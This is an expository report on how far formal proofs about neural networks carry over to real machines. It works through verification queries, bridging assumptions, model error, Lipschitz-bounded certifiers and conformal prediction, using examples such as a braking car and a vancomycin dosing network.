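# What Evidence Justifies Trusting a Neural Network Before Relying on Its Formal Verification

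## What a proof about a neural network assumes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the function fits a body of examples. The function takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings, pixel values or a patient's age and temperature, and returns another list, which might encode a steering command or a dose. The computation runs in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

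Engineers would like to use neural networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a mistake can injure or kill. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Validation checks whether a model, specification or system suits its real use, rather than whether it meets a specification. A network can satisfy a specification that omits what its users need, and a correct proof can rest on an inaccurate description of the world. The proof's value in a real car therefore depends on evidence about its assumptions, which the proof itself cannot supply.

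### What a verifier proves

A verification query consists of a network $f$, a pre-condition that defines a set of inputs $X$, and a post-condition that defines the set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The claim to prove is that $f(x)$ lies in $Y$ for every $x$ in $X$. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the field's annual contest. The 2026 contest comprised 3,618 such queries over 553 networks, which range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. One long-standing set of queries concerns ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each.

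A verifier tries to rule out a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. The leading tools do this with bounds, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett explain in *Closing the Loop* (2026). The tool computes two linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above everywhere in $X$. If every output the bounds allow lies in $Y$, the proof is complete. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem, either by cutting $X$ in two or by treating the "on" and "off" states of one ReLU unit as separate cases, and bounds each piece again. It stops when it has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

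The result is a mathematical theorem, and it covers only the property and inputs it specifies. Some of the contest's queries concern two small image classifiers, and the tool must prove that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 does not alter the label of a given picture. The two networks label 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered pictures correctly, and a proof of stability around one picture does not change those figures. The set $X$ can also be chosen for convenience. In a benchmark on electrical power grids, the pre-condition lets the loads vary in a way that its proposers say does not exactly match physical laws.

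In *Verification of the learned model*, practical guidance from York's Assuring Autonomy programme, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for more than a completed proof. They want each verified property to correspond to something meaningful in the system that will use the network. For a self-driving car, they note, robustness to image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to weather. They also want the results to be reported with their limitations and assumptions.

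### The network alone and the network in its surroundings

The queries so far concern a network in isolation, which specialists call open-loop verification. A controller does not work in isolation. Its command moves a machine, the machine's new state comes back as the next input, and small deviations can build up around the loop. To prove anything about the loop, the verifier needs a world model: a description, written by hand or learned, of how the surroundings respond to the system's actions. Akinwande and colleagues write one step of the loop as

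$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon\big)\,\delta$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the machine at step $t$, $u$ the network, $B$ a matrix describing how the network's commands affect the state, $F$ the machine's own dynamics, $\delta$ the length of a time step and $\epsilon$ a disturbance that may take any value in a stated set $E$. The system counts as safe if every trajectory from the stated starting states reaches a goal region within the time allowed and touches no unsafe state on the way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of proof, and describes the closed-loop specification as being about the states of a "plant model", where "plant" is the control engineer's word for the machine being controlled. Closed-loop proofs are much harder to compute. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle, because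 current solvers do not handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous machines.

Suppose a neural network controls the brakes of a car, and an obstacle stands 40 m ahead. A closed-loop proof shows that the modelled car stops within 36 m, leaving a margin of 4 m, for every speed, load and road surface in a stated set. That set should match the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. An open-loop proof about the same network could show that it commands full braking whenever the distance reading falls below a threshold. It could not show where the car stops, because it does not model the tyres or the road.

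### Two places for a network in a proof

In the braking example, the proof is about the network's behaviour. A network can also serve as the $F$ in the equation. Engineers may derive $F$ from Newton's laws and measured constants, or fit it to recordings of the machine. A fitted model that predicts the machine's next physical state is called a learned dynamics model, and it is now often a neural network.

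Both roles occur in one of the contest's benchmarks, which Ladner and colleagues list as LSNC-ReLU. A network steers a quadrotor, a four-propeller aircraft, in two dimensions. The task is to prove that the aircraft settles into a stable state by showing that a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy, falls along every trajectory. Earlier work used general nonlinear equations for the aircraft's motion. The benchmark's proposers replaced them with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate the motion, so that ReLU would be the only nonlinearity the verifier had to handle. The whole model has 275 parameters. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises the trained approximation.

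Verification can catch an error in the controller network but not one in the dynamics network. The proof covers whatever the controller's weights compute, so if an error there violates the property, the proof fails and the verifier produces a counterexample. But the verifier treats the dynamics network's output as what happens next. If that network has learned, for instance, that the craft recovers from a steep tilt faster than it really does, no counterexample exposes the error, because the proof includes no real behavior to compare with the prediction. The gap between what a model predicts and what the real system does is called model error, and only observation of the real system can reveal it.

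### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this dependence a logical form. They work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property proved of a model $m$ together with the material used to build it, $x$, such as training data and calibration logs. An operational guarantee $G$ is the corresponding property of the real system $w$ in its real environment $e$. An assumption $A$ is a condition on all four at once, written $u = (w, e, m, x)$, and it must be possible for observation to show it false. With $\models$ read as "satisfies", the relation is

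$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\land\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

An abstract guarantee plus a true assumption yields an operational guarantee. Li and colleagues compare the assumption to a bridge, so this report calls a testable condition that links the two guarantees a "bridging assumption". For the braking car, the abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is that the modelled car stops within 36 m, and the operational guarantee $G$ is that the real car stops in less than 40 m. The bridging assumption is that the real stopping distance exceeds the model's by less than 4 m everywhere in the operational design domain. Li and colleagues' own example is the assumption that there is no distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data encountered in use. Some methods use past data to attach a confidence level to a network's predictions,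 and that confidence level is no longer guaranteed when the distribution shifts.

If $A$ is false, the car may still stop in time, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to. $A$ must also include every assumption the proof uses. If it omits the assumption that the distance sensor reads correctly, the implication can fail even when every listed assumption is true.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the study of checks and fallbacks during operation. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, applying 637 tags in total. Modelling assumptions accounted for 53.8% of all tags. The properties of the chosen mathematical abstraction made up 35.5% of all tags, and model validity, the claim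 that the model is faithful to the machine over the stated operating domain, made up 14.3%. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%.

Few papers stated assumptions specifically about neural networks. Those assumptions mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a quantity can change as its inputs change. Most papers with a neural component described it in general terms, for instance as a smooth function. Li and colleagues point out that when a guarantee based on such a description fails in practice, nobody can tell whether the network's properties were responsible or whether anyone had examined them.

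These figures count the assumptions that authors wrote down, not how often anyone tested them. The 14.3% is a share of tags, so it does not mean that one assumption in seven concerns model validity. Li and colleagues also caution that human coders assigned the tags, that the broad "abstraction" tag may include cases that belonged under other tags, and that the search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification. Some omissions may reflect page limits rather than neglect in the deployed systems. Even so, model validity was the second most common tag for nearly every kind of guarantee, which makes it hard to treat as a detail to settle after the mathematics.

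### Why nobody can prove the world model true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that a model of a natural system cannot be proved valid. Their examples were models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some meant to support decisions about storing nuclear waste. By "verify" they meant "establish as true", and they held that this is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed and nothing outside can interfere. They allowed that an algorithm inside a computer model may be verifiable. A proof about a network's arithmetic likewise concerns a closed system.

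A model of a natural system is open because it needs parameters that nobody knows completely, it averages out whatever happens below a certain scale, and the measurements behind it rest on assumptions. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, though it may be hard to tell what. Oreskes and colleagues consider a successful prediction a worse problem, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out.

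Errors in a model of the braking car can cancel at one speed and become dangerous at another. Suppose the model overstates the tyres' grip, which makes the predicted stopping distance too short, and also overstates the delay before the brakes engage, which makes it too long. At one test speed the two errors cancel, and the predicted distance matches the measured one. But the distance travelled during the delay grows in proportion to speed, while the distance spent braking grows with the square of speed. Above the test speed, the grip error is therefore larger than the delay error, and the real car travels farther before stopping than the model predicts.

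Concluding that a model is true because its predictions match observations is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues allow that successful predictions can confirm a model to a degree. The more numerous and varied those predictions are, the more probable it is that the model is free of serious flaws. They thought the same limits probably held for many artificial intelligence models, and concluded that such models are mainly valuable as aids to thought.

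An engineer can accept the logic but resist that conclusion, because the proof never needed a true model. Any usable model of a car leaves things out, so it is strictly false before anyone collects data. In *Model Evaluation* (2024), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker notes that a model's quality can mean accurate and comprehensive representation, but can also mean fitness for a purpose. She has championed a view of the second kind, adequacy for purpose, on which a model is good if given people, using it in a given way and in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve a stated aim. A model can be adequate for one aim and useless for another, and success at the first is little evidence that it will succeed at the second. When the aim is to carry a proof over to a machine, adequacy means that the model error is smaller than the margin in the proof.

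### What the margin has to cover

Let $d_{\text{model}}$ be the car's stopping distance in the model, and let $e$ be the most by which the real distance can exceed it. The proof gives $d_{\text{model}} \le 36$ m, so the real distance is at most $36 + e$ metres, and the car stops short of the obstacle whenever $e < 4$ m.

Only errors that understate the stopping distance undermine this proof. A model that overstates every stopping distance by 10 m describes the car poorly but is adequate for the proof. If the operational design domain includes wet cobbles, a model that understates the distance there by 5 m is inadequate, even if it is right to within 30 cm on average. Average accuracy, the figure that developers of learned models most often quote, is therefore not enough to show that a model is adequate.

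The 4 m margin also has to cover all sources of error combined. Under constant deceleration, the stopping distance is $v^2/2a$ for speed $v$ and deceleration $a$. If the real brakes deliver 10% less deceleration than the modelled ones, the stopping distance grows from 36 m to 40 m, which uses up the margin at any speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), an unmodelled delay of 0.2 seconds also uses up the 4 m. At that speed, a 5% shortfall in deceleration combined with a 0.1-second delay stops the car after 39.9 m. If two teams each checked one of these errors against the full margin, both could report success and the car could still hit the obstacle.

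Engineers can instead account for model error in the proof. They enlarge the disturbance set $E$ in the loop equation until it contains every discrepancy they expect between $F$ and the real machine. The theorem then covers all those discrepancies, but the computation is harder and the property may no longer hold. A bridging assumption is still needed, namely that the real discrepancies lie in $E$.

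The argument of Oreskes and colleagues still applies when the claim is only that a model is adequate, rather than true. "The error stays below 4 m throughout the operational design domain" is a general claim about an open system, so no finite set of measurements can prove it. Measurements can support it, but how much depends on further assumptions. The claim is still much weaker than "the model is true", and it is specific enough to test. A wide margin makes the test easier, because coarse measurements can distinguish an error of 1 m from one of 4 m but would be too coarse to check a margin of 10 cm.

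### A dosing network with a proof and no evaluation

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) presents an unusually clear example of a proof that gives little evidence of a network's fitness for use. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little fails to control the infection. The paper's network receives a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and prescribes a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Its training data came from simulations in which a rule-based controller treated 50 patients over 24 days.

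The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however long treatment lasts. Automated verifiers cannot reason over an unlimited time, so the researchers divided the work. Write $\kappa$ for the peak concentration that one unit of the drug produces in a given patient, and $f(c)$ for the dose that the network prescribes at concentration $c$. The property they check on the network alone amounts to

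$$c + \kappa f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}$$

Marabou, a network verifier, checks this inequality for one step. A second proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, shows by induction that the inequality is enough to keep the concentration within the limit for any number of doses. Doses are far enough apart that all earlier ones have passed their peak, so their contribution can only fall, and the new dose adds at most $\kappa f(c)$. If the concentration was within the limit before the dose, it stays within it afterwards, and the same reasoning applies to the next dose.

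However, the specification sets only an upper limit on the concentration. A network that gave every patient a tiny dose would satisfy it but leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues say that they have not evaluated the network, and that they kept it small because they did not mean it to perform well, only to show that training can produce a network with the required property. This does not make the proof defective, but the proof covers only overdose in a model, and a doctor would also want to know whether patients recover.

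The overdose guarantee also has bridging assumptions. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, although more accurate models with several compartments exist. The simulator that generated the training data adjusts this volume for each patient's age and weight, but the proof uses a baseline value, because the adjustment would have made the property nonlinear and the verifier could not have handled it. Concentration is inversely proportional to volume, so if a patient's real volume is 20% smaller than the value in the proof, each dose raises the concentration by 25% more than the proof assumes. The inequality allows concentrations right up to $C_{\text{safe}}$, so the proof has no margin for this error unless somebody sets $C_{\text{safe}}$ well below the harmful level.

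The "total concentration" in the main theorem also has a gap, because it counts only the controller's own doses. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is then left out of the sum. The induction could probably be extended to include it, but the theorem as written does not cover a patient who arrives part-way through a course of treatment. Rocq checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but validation is needed to show whether the definitions describe the patient.

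### The order of work and the order of logic

Some published workflows put formal verification late so that engineers can first find and fix the network's errors, not so that they can settle the proof's assumptions. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) describes one such workflow from FOCETA, a European Union research project. After training, engineers subject the network to falsification, a deliberate search for inputs on which it decides wrongly. They also check explanations for cases where the network's apparent reasons conflict with how a person perceives the same input. When the network decides wrongly, they look for an explanation, and when an explanation is odd, they use it to choose new inputs to test. They address the failures with further training or synthetic data. Formal verification starts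 only when neither activity finds any more errors.

Engineers probably search for wrong decisions before attempting a proof in order to save computation. Bensalem and colleagues stress that the computation needed for verification rises steeply with the size of the model, and a quick search that finds one wrong decision already refutes the property the proof would have tried to establish. Searching first is sound project management, but the theorem would be just as true if the engineers had run the verifier first and it had succeeded. A search that finds no wrong decisions also doesn't confirm the bridging assumption. If the search runs in a simulator, it shares the simulator's errors, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily a real one.

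The operational guarantee depends logically on the assumption, regardless of when the evidence for that assumption is gathered. Evidence about the car's tyres can come before the proof or years later from cars on the road. Some of the later evidence may come from a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. The evidence can also be of a kind that the proof doesn't use. A proof treats every input in its set alike, whereas a reliability estimate weights each error by the operational profile, which is how often each condition or input occurs in real use. Bensalem and colleagues consider absolute guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain, and they favour statistical ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can draw on both kinds of guarantee.

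The decision to rely on the proof depends on when the measurements are made. If the engineers prove the 36 m figure in January but don't measure real stopping distances until June, then in March the only evidence that the car will stop for a real obstacle is a theorem about a model. If they retrain the braking network in July, they need a new proof, but their measurements of tyres and brakes are still valid. Fitting different tyres would mean repeating the measurements, though the theorem would still hold.

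## Comparing a learned dynamics model with the real machine

Engineers can measure model error directly by putting the machine in a known state, giving it a command, recording the next state and subtracting the model's prediction. Each measurement gives the error at one combination of state and command, but a closed-loop proof needs the error to stay within the proof's margin at every combination the machine may meet. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite number of such measurements can support a useful worst-case guarantee without an assumption about the error between the measured combinations.

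### Two machines with identical test data

The theorem concerns a machine with a nominal model, which may come from physics, a simulator or an existing model. The machine's real next state equals the model's prediction plus an unknown error $r(z)$, where $z$ is the current state and command together. The test data are single steps, each measured to within a known tolerance. Someone proposes a fixed sequence of commands and wants to know, before running it, whether the machine will hit anything.

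A certifier is a procedure for answering this question. It takes the model, the data and the commands, and returns either no result or a tube, which is a set of possible states for each time step. If the tube stays clear of every obstacle, the certifier approves the commands. The certifier is sound if its tube contains the path of every machine that could have produced the data, and informative if the tube's width stays below a stated finite limit.

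The proof constructs two machines that the tests cannot tell apart. Start with any smooth error function $r_0$ that fits the data, and follow the path it implies until the machine reaches a combination $z^*$ that nobody tested. Because the data are finite, some small region around $z^*$ contains no test, and a small enough region also excludes every other point on the path. Let $\phi$ be a smooth bump that equals 1 at $z^*$ and 0 outside the region. For any height $a$, define

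$$r^{+}(z) = r_0(z) + a\,\phi(z), \qquad r^{-}(z) = r_0(z) - a\,\phi(z)$$

where the bump affects one coordinate of the next state, such as position.

Both machines match $r_0$ at every tested point, so either could have produced the data. They follow the same path as far as $z^*$, but land $2a$ apart on the next step. A deterministic certifier receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same tube. If the tube is sound for both machines, it contains both positions, and half its width is at least $a$. Because the data put no limit on $a$, no finite width is enough.

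A certifier can have at most two of three properties: soundness, finite width, and freedom from assumptions about the error away from the data. Huang and colleagues call this a trilemma. Two cars could have the same stopping distance in every braking test and still differ by any amount on an untested road surface. More tests alone do not help, because the error can be arbitrarily large between test points, however close together they are.

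Real cars rarely have such spikes in their behaviour, and the theorem applies only to deterministic certifiers whose certificates must hold for every machine consistent with the data. It does not rule out a method guaranteed to be right 95% of the time. The theorem also assumes commands fixed in advance, whereas the braking network's commands depend on sensor readings. Feedback probably would not avoid the problem, since both machines are in the same state when they reach $z^*$ and a controller would give both the same command. Feedback could only shrink the gap afterwards.

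Some assumption about smoothness makes the problem manageable. Suppose the error's size, slope and curvature all have known limits. The bump can then be only so high, and a sound tube can have a finite width. Huang and colleagues show that the half-width at the end of the sequence is still at least

$$a\,g - C a^2$$

where $a$ is a permitted bump height, $g$ is the factor by which the machine's later motion magnifies or shrinks a small difference in state, and $C$ allows for curvature in that motion. Extra tests now help. Halving the radius of the untested region halves the bump height that the slope limit permits, and cuts the height that the curvature limit permits to a quarter.

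### Limiting how fast the error can change

Huang and colleagues build their own certifier, ForeReach, on a Lipschitz bound on the model error. For a single input, the bound is a number $L$ such that

$$|r(z) - r(z')| \le L\,|z - z'|$$

for every pair of points in a stated region. The full version has a separate limit for each combination of state variable and input.

Suppose the error in the braking car's model depends only on the friction coefficient between tyre and road, where a higher number means more grip. Engineers test the car at a friction of 0.7 and find that the model understates the stopping distance by 1 m. The car will also drive on roads with a friction of 0.5. If the error changes by at most 10 m per unit of friction, it can grow by at most $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ m. The error at 0.5 is then at most 3 m, which is within the 4 m margin, so the proof carries over to the real car.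 If the limit is 20 m per unit, the error may reach 5 m and the proof does not carry over. The test result is the same in both cases, so engineers can rely on the proof at 0.5 only if they can justify a limit below 15 m per unit.

The justification has to come from outside the test data, for example from physics with stated ranges for the unknown quantities. Suppose the model's only mistake is that the real brakes deliver a fixed fraction less deceleration than it assumes, somewhere between 0 and 15%. For a stop from 18 m/s (65 km/h) at a friction of 0.5, the modelled distance is 33 m, and a 15% shortfall would add 5.8 m, more than the margin. But the same formula shows that the error changes by at most 11.7 m per unit of friction between 0.5 and 0.7. If the 1 m error at 0.7 came from a stop at the same speed, the error at 0.5 is therefore at most 3.3 m. This bound requires both the physics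 and the measurement. It also depends on the assumption that the model is wrong only about the brakes. If the tyres start to slide on a film of water at 0.55, the real error can grow much faster.

Huang and colleagues mention two other ways to obtain a bound. Interval optimisation, a search method that returns guaranteed limits, can bound the slope of a known formula. Engineers can also train a second model to predict the error and compute a certified Lipschitz bound for that model, but they then need an independent bound on the difference between its predictions and the real error.

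Measurements can refute a proposed bound. Let $\tilde r_i$ and $\tilde r_j$ be the errors measured at $z_i$ and $z_j$, each accurate to within $\sigma$. If

$$|\tilde r_i - \tilde r_j| > L\,|z_i - z_j| + 2\sigma$$

then either $L$ or $\sigma$ is too small. Say the engineers add a stop at a friction of 0.65 and measure an error of 1.8 m, and that both measurements are good to 0.1 m. The error has changed by 0.8 m. A limit of 10 m per unit allows 0.5 m of real change and 0.2 m of measurement error, so the new stop refutes it. A limit of 20 m per unit survives.

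Passing the test does not establish the Lipschitz bound. As the bump construction shows, a bump steep enough to violate the bound can fit between any two tests without changing any measurement. The bound is therefore a bridging assumption.

Given a bound, ForeReach works forward one step at a time:

1. It checks every pair of measurements against the bound and declines if any pair refutes it.
2. It collects all the states the machine might now be in, and declines if any of them lies outside the region where the bound is supposed to hold.
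3. For each measurement, it computes the range of errors possible at those states, which widens with distance from the measurement, and keeps only the values that every measurement allows.
4. It adds this range to the model's prediction to get the next set of states, and returns to step 2 until the commands run out.
5. It approves the commands only if the whole tube stays clear of the obstacles.

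The option to decline to make a prediction matters for safety. *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026), a position paper on physical systems such as data-centre cooling, proposes an acceptance test for models. For every proposed action, the model must either give a prediction within a certified tolerance or flag that it cannot. A model fails if it makes a confident prediction outside the region where it is valid. ForeReach meets this test if its Lipschitz bound is correct.

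### Benchmarks with right and wrong bounds

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on two simulated systems, a point mass moving in a plane and a car with six state variables. In each, a second, more complicated set of equations stood in for the real machine. The car's behaviour departs from the nominal model in hard turns. For each system, they tried plans that stayed in a corridor covered by the test data and plans that entered regions with no test data.

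For the point mass, ForeReach was compared with a method that fits a single error bound to all the measurements and applies it everywhere. That method approved every plan that left the region covered by the data, although none of its tubes contained the machine's actual path and half of the approved plans were unsafe. ForeReach approved none of the plans that left this region and 99.8% of the safe plans near the data.

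The results for the car, with 400 measurements, show two ways for a method to fail:

| Method | Actual path inside the tube, away from the data | Safe plans approved, near the data |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% | 98% |
| One error bound for all data | 4% | 98% |
| One error bound per region | 90% | 7% |
| Gaussian process band, three standard deviations | 10% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz-based method | 100% | 0% |

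A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty band to each prediction. Here its band was usually too narrow away from the data, while the earlier Lipschitz-based method was so conservative that it approved nothing. ForeReach's 100% in the first column counts only completed tubes. Away from the data, ForeReach declined 94.7% of the plans before completing a tube and the rest at the obstacle check.

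More data made the single error bound less reliable away from the data. Its tubes contained 42% of the paths there with 25 measurements, but only 4% with 400. The extra measurements all lay in the same corridor, so they made the method more confident but gave no information about the places the other plans visited. With the extra data, ForeReach's approval rate for safe plans in the corridor rose from 49% to 98%, but it still declined to approve plans elsewhere.

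In another experiment, a trained network produced the plans. ForeReach approved 69.5% of the safe plans when 400 measurements were placed on a fixed grid, and 97.1% when the same number were placed where the network's plans tended to go.

These comparisons favour ForeReach in one respect. Huang and colleagues wrote the equations for the simulated machines, so they could check the Lipschitz bounds against the exact formula for the model error, which nobody has for a real car. A smaller study came closer to engineering practice by deriving the bound from ranges for the machine's design parameters. ForeReach approved 99.3% of the safe plans near the data with ranges of ±5% and 87% with ranges of ±20%, with no false approvals among the plans away from the data. But those ranges were centred on the true parameters, which a real team would have to establish.

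The researchers also gave ForeReach too small a bound on the slope of the model error. The error in this experiment was flat at low speed, where all the measurements lay, and rose sharply above a certain speed. Its steepest slope was almost 32 times the bound, but the bound passed the pairwise check because every pair of measurements was consistent with it. ForeReach approved the plan, and the simulated machine reached the obstacle. When the researchers added measurement noise, the bound passed the check again. ForeReach declined the plan this time, but only because the noise happened to widen the tube enough, not because anything had detected the wrong bound. The check rejected the bound only after the researchers halved it, and then in only 9 of 140 conditions.

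### Measuring the gap to a simulator

Real tests are slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often compare a simple model with a detailed simulator. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) turn that comparison into a formula for the model error and use it to design a controller. They started from a failure of their earlier method, which assumed that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and command. They had used that method to design a controller for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. In 1,000 runs from one starting position in the Gazebo simulator, random variation led to 44 collisions.

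The new method estimates a simulation-gap function $\gamma(x,u)$, which is meant to exceed the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result at every state $x$ and command $u$. For the TurtleBot, it works as follows:

1. Choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. Here $\epsilon$ was 0.017. The robot has 441 possible commands, combinations of 21 speeds and 21 turning rates.
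2. For each sample state and command, run the simulator 1,000 times for a hundredth of a second, average the results and subtract the model's prediction.
3. Fit a simple function $q(x,u)$ that exceeds every measured difference by at least a tolerance $\delta_1$, while keeping its highest value as low as possible.
4. Extend the result to the states between samples, using a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a second tolerance $\delta_2$:

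$$\gamma(x,u) = q(x,u) + L\epsilon + \delta_2$$

5. Design a controller that succeeds in the model under any disturbance up to $\gamma(x,u)$.

The tolerances are there because an average over 1,000 runs differs a little from the true average. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a large difference. If $M$ bounds the variance of the simulator's output and $n$ is the number of runs, the method's failure probability for one coordinate of the state is at most

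$$\frac{M}{\delta_1^2\,n} + \frac{2M}{\delta_2^2\,n}$$

With the new controller, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Data collection took about 8.7 hours. Sangeerth and colleagues report a guarantee of 95.95%, but it applies only to the robot's average path. An average path can pass safely between obstacles while individual runs hit them, so the theorem does not imply that the robot will avoid collisions. The researchers acknowledge this and leave a guarantee for individual paths to future work.

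The 95.95% guarantee is also hard to reproduce. With the variance bounds, tolerances and number of runs that the paper lists, the formula gives a failure probability of 21% for each of the two position coordinates and about 1% for the heading, so the guarantee is about 57%. A misprint in one of the listed values may explain the difference. A separate weakness is that the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, whereas the controller relies on the gap function at every state along its path. A small failure probability at each state does not imply an equally small probability of failure somewhere along the path.

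Step 4 needs Lipschitz constants for both the model and the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues say this assumption is not restrictive because the constants can be estimated from data. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample to the general claim, an error function that is flat at every measured point but rises beyond those points. Three slope estimators from the literature all returned 0.000 for this function, which would mean that the error never changes.

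The counterexample applies less strongly to the TurtleBot study. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the measurements stopped short of the speeds at which the error rose, whereas the TurtleBot samples cover the whole state space. An unnoticed rise would have to fit between neighbouring samples, which is unlikely for a robot rolling on a flat floor, though a wheel striking a kerb could produce one. Dense sampling therefore makes an estimated constant plausible but does not prove that it is a bound, and the stated confidence level leaves out the chance that the estimate is too low. Dense sampling is practical here only because the robot has three state variables, and the number of samples needed rises steeply with each additional variable.

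The larger limitation is that the gap function measures the distance from the model to a simulator. The model's error on the real machine can be as large as that distance plus the simulator's own error. If the braking model and a detailed simulator differ by at most 1.5 m, only 2.5 m of the 4 m margin is left for the simulator's error. If both assume new tyres, they will agree closely, and the comparison will not reveal the effect of worn ones. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality and plan to measure the gap with real-world data later.

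### Bounding the next error statistically

Conformal prediction takes a different approach: it bounds the next error with a stated probability and needs no Lipschitz bound. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, describe the basic procedure. Engineers set aside some measurements that they did not use to train the model, called the calibration set, and sort the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. With $n$ calibration errors and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the error at position

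$$k = \lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$$

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. The 95th smallest error is then a bound on the next error with at least 95% probability.

If nothing distinguishes the new error in advance from the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all sorted, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. If engineers record 99 stops of the braking car and the 95th smallest understatement of the stopping distance is 2.6 m, there is at least a 95% probability that the model will understate the next stopping distance by at most 2.6 m, which is within the 4 m margin.

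The condition that nothing distinguishes the new error from the others is called exchangeability. Formally, the joint probability distribution of all 100 errors must be the same in whatever order they are listed. The method suits neural networks because it works with any kind of model and does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. But exchangeability fails if the calibration stops took place in summer and the next one is in January, or if the brakes have worn since calibration.

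The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as possible new stops. A team has only one calibration set, and the probability that its bound holds for a new stop may be above or below 95%. With 99 calibration errors, that probability has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets. A finite bound with failure probability $\delta$ requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ calibration errors, which is 19 for 95% confidence, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million.

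Errors at successive time steps in one run don't count as separate calibration errors, because they depend on one another. A car that brakes weakly at one moment will probably brake weakly at the next. Hsu and Tsukamoto therefore use only the largest error in each run as a calibration error, and the resulting bound covers the whole of a new run.

They also describe a weighted version for cases where exchangeability only approximately holds. It gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the new case, and it lowers the guaranteed probability according to how much the distributions differ. Using it requires knowing or bounding that difference. Huang and colleagues applied a simplified form of one such method's equations to their simulated car. With 400 calibration measurements, the bound on the failure probability was about 30, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed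 1.

### From a bounded error to a safe path

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine conformal prediction with closed-loop formal verification. They run a learned dynamics model forward from a starting state under the controller, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. They then apply conformal prediction to 1,000 calibration runs to set an error allowance for each step. Each prediction and its allowance define a set of states, and a verifier checks that none of them is unsafe.

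The check covers one starting state at a time, so they repeat it for $N = 2{,}000$ randomly chosen starting states and count the number $V$ that pass. Their lower bound on the probability that a run stays safe is

$$\left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

The square root term corrects for checking only a sample of starting states, $\alpha$ is the failure probability of the conformal bound, and $\delta$ is the chance that the sample is misleading. Ma and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the guaranteed probability of safety is $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 83%. The strongest possible guarantee at these settings therefore still allows roughly one run in six to become unsafe.

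By multiplying the probabilities, the formula also assumes that the conformal bound holds with 90% probability from each starting state separately. Standard conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over starting states, and the failures could be concentrated among the states that passed the check. Adding the failure probabilities instead of multiplying the success probabilities is more cautious, and in the best case it lowers the guarantee only from about 83% to 82%. The difference grows when fewer starting states pass.

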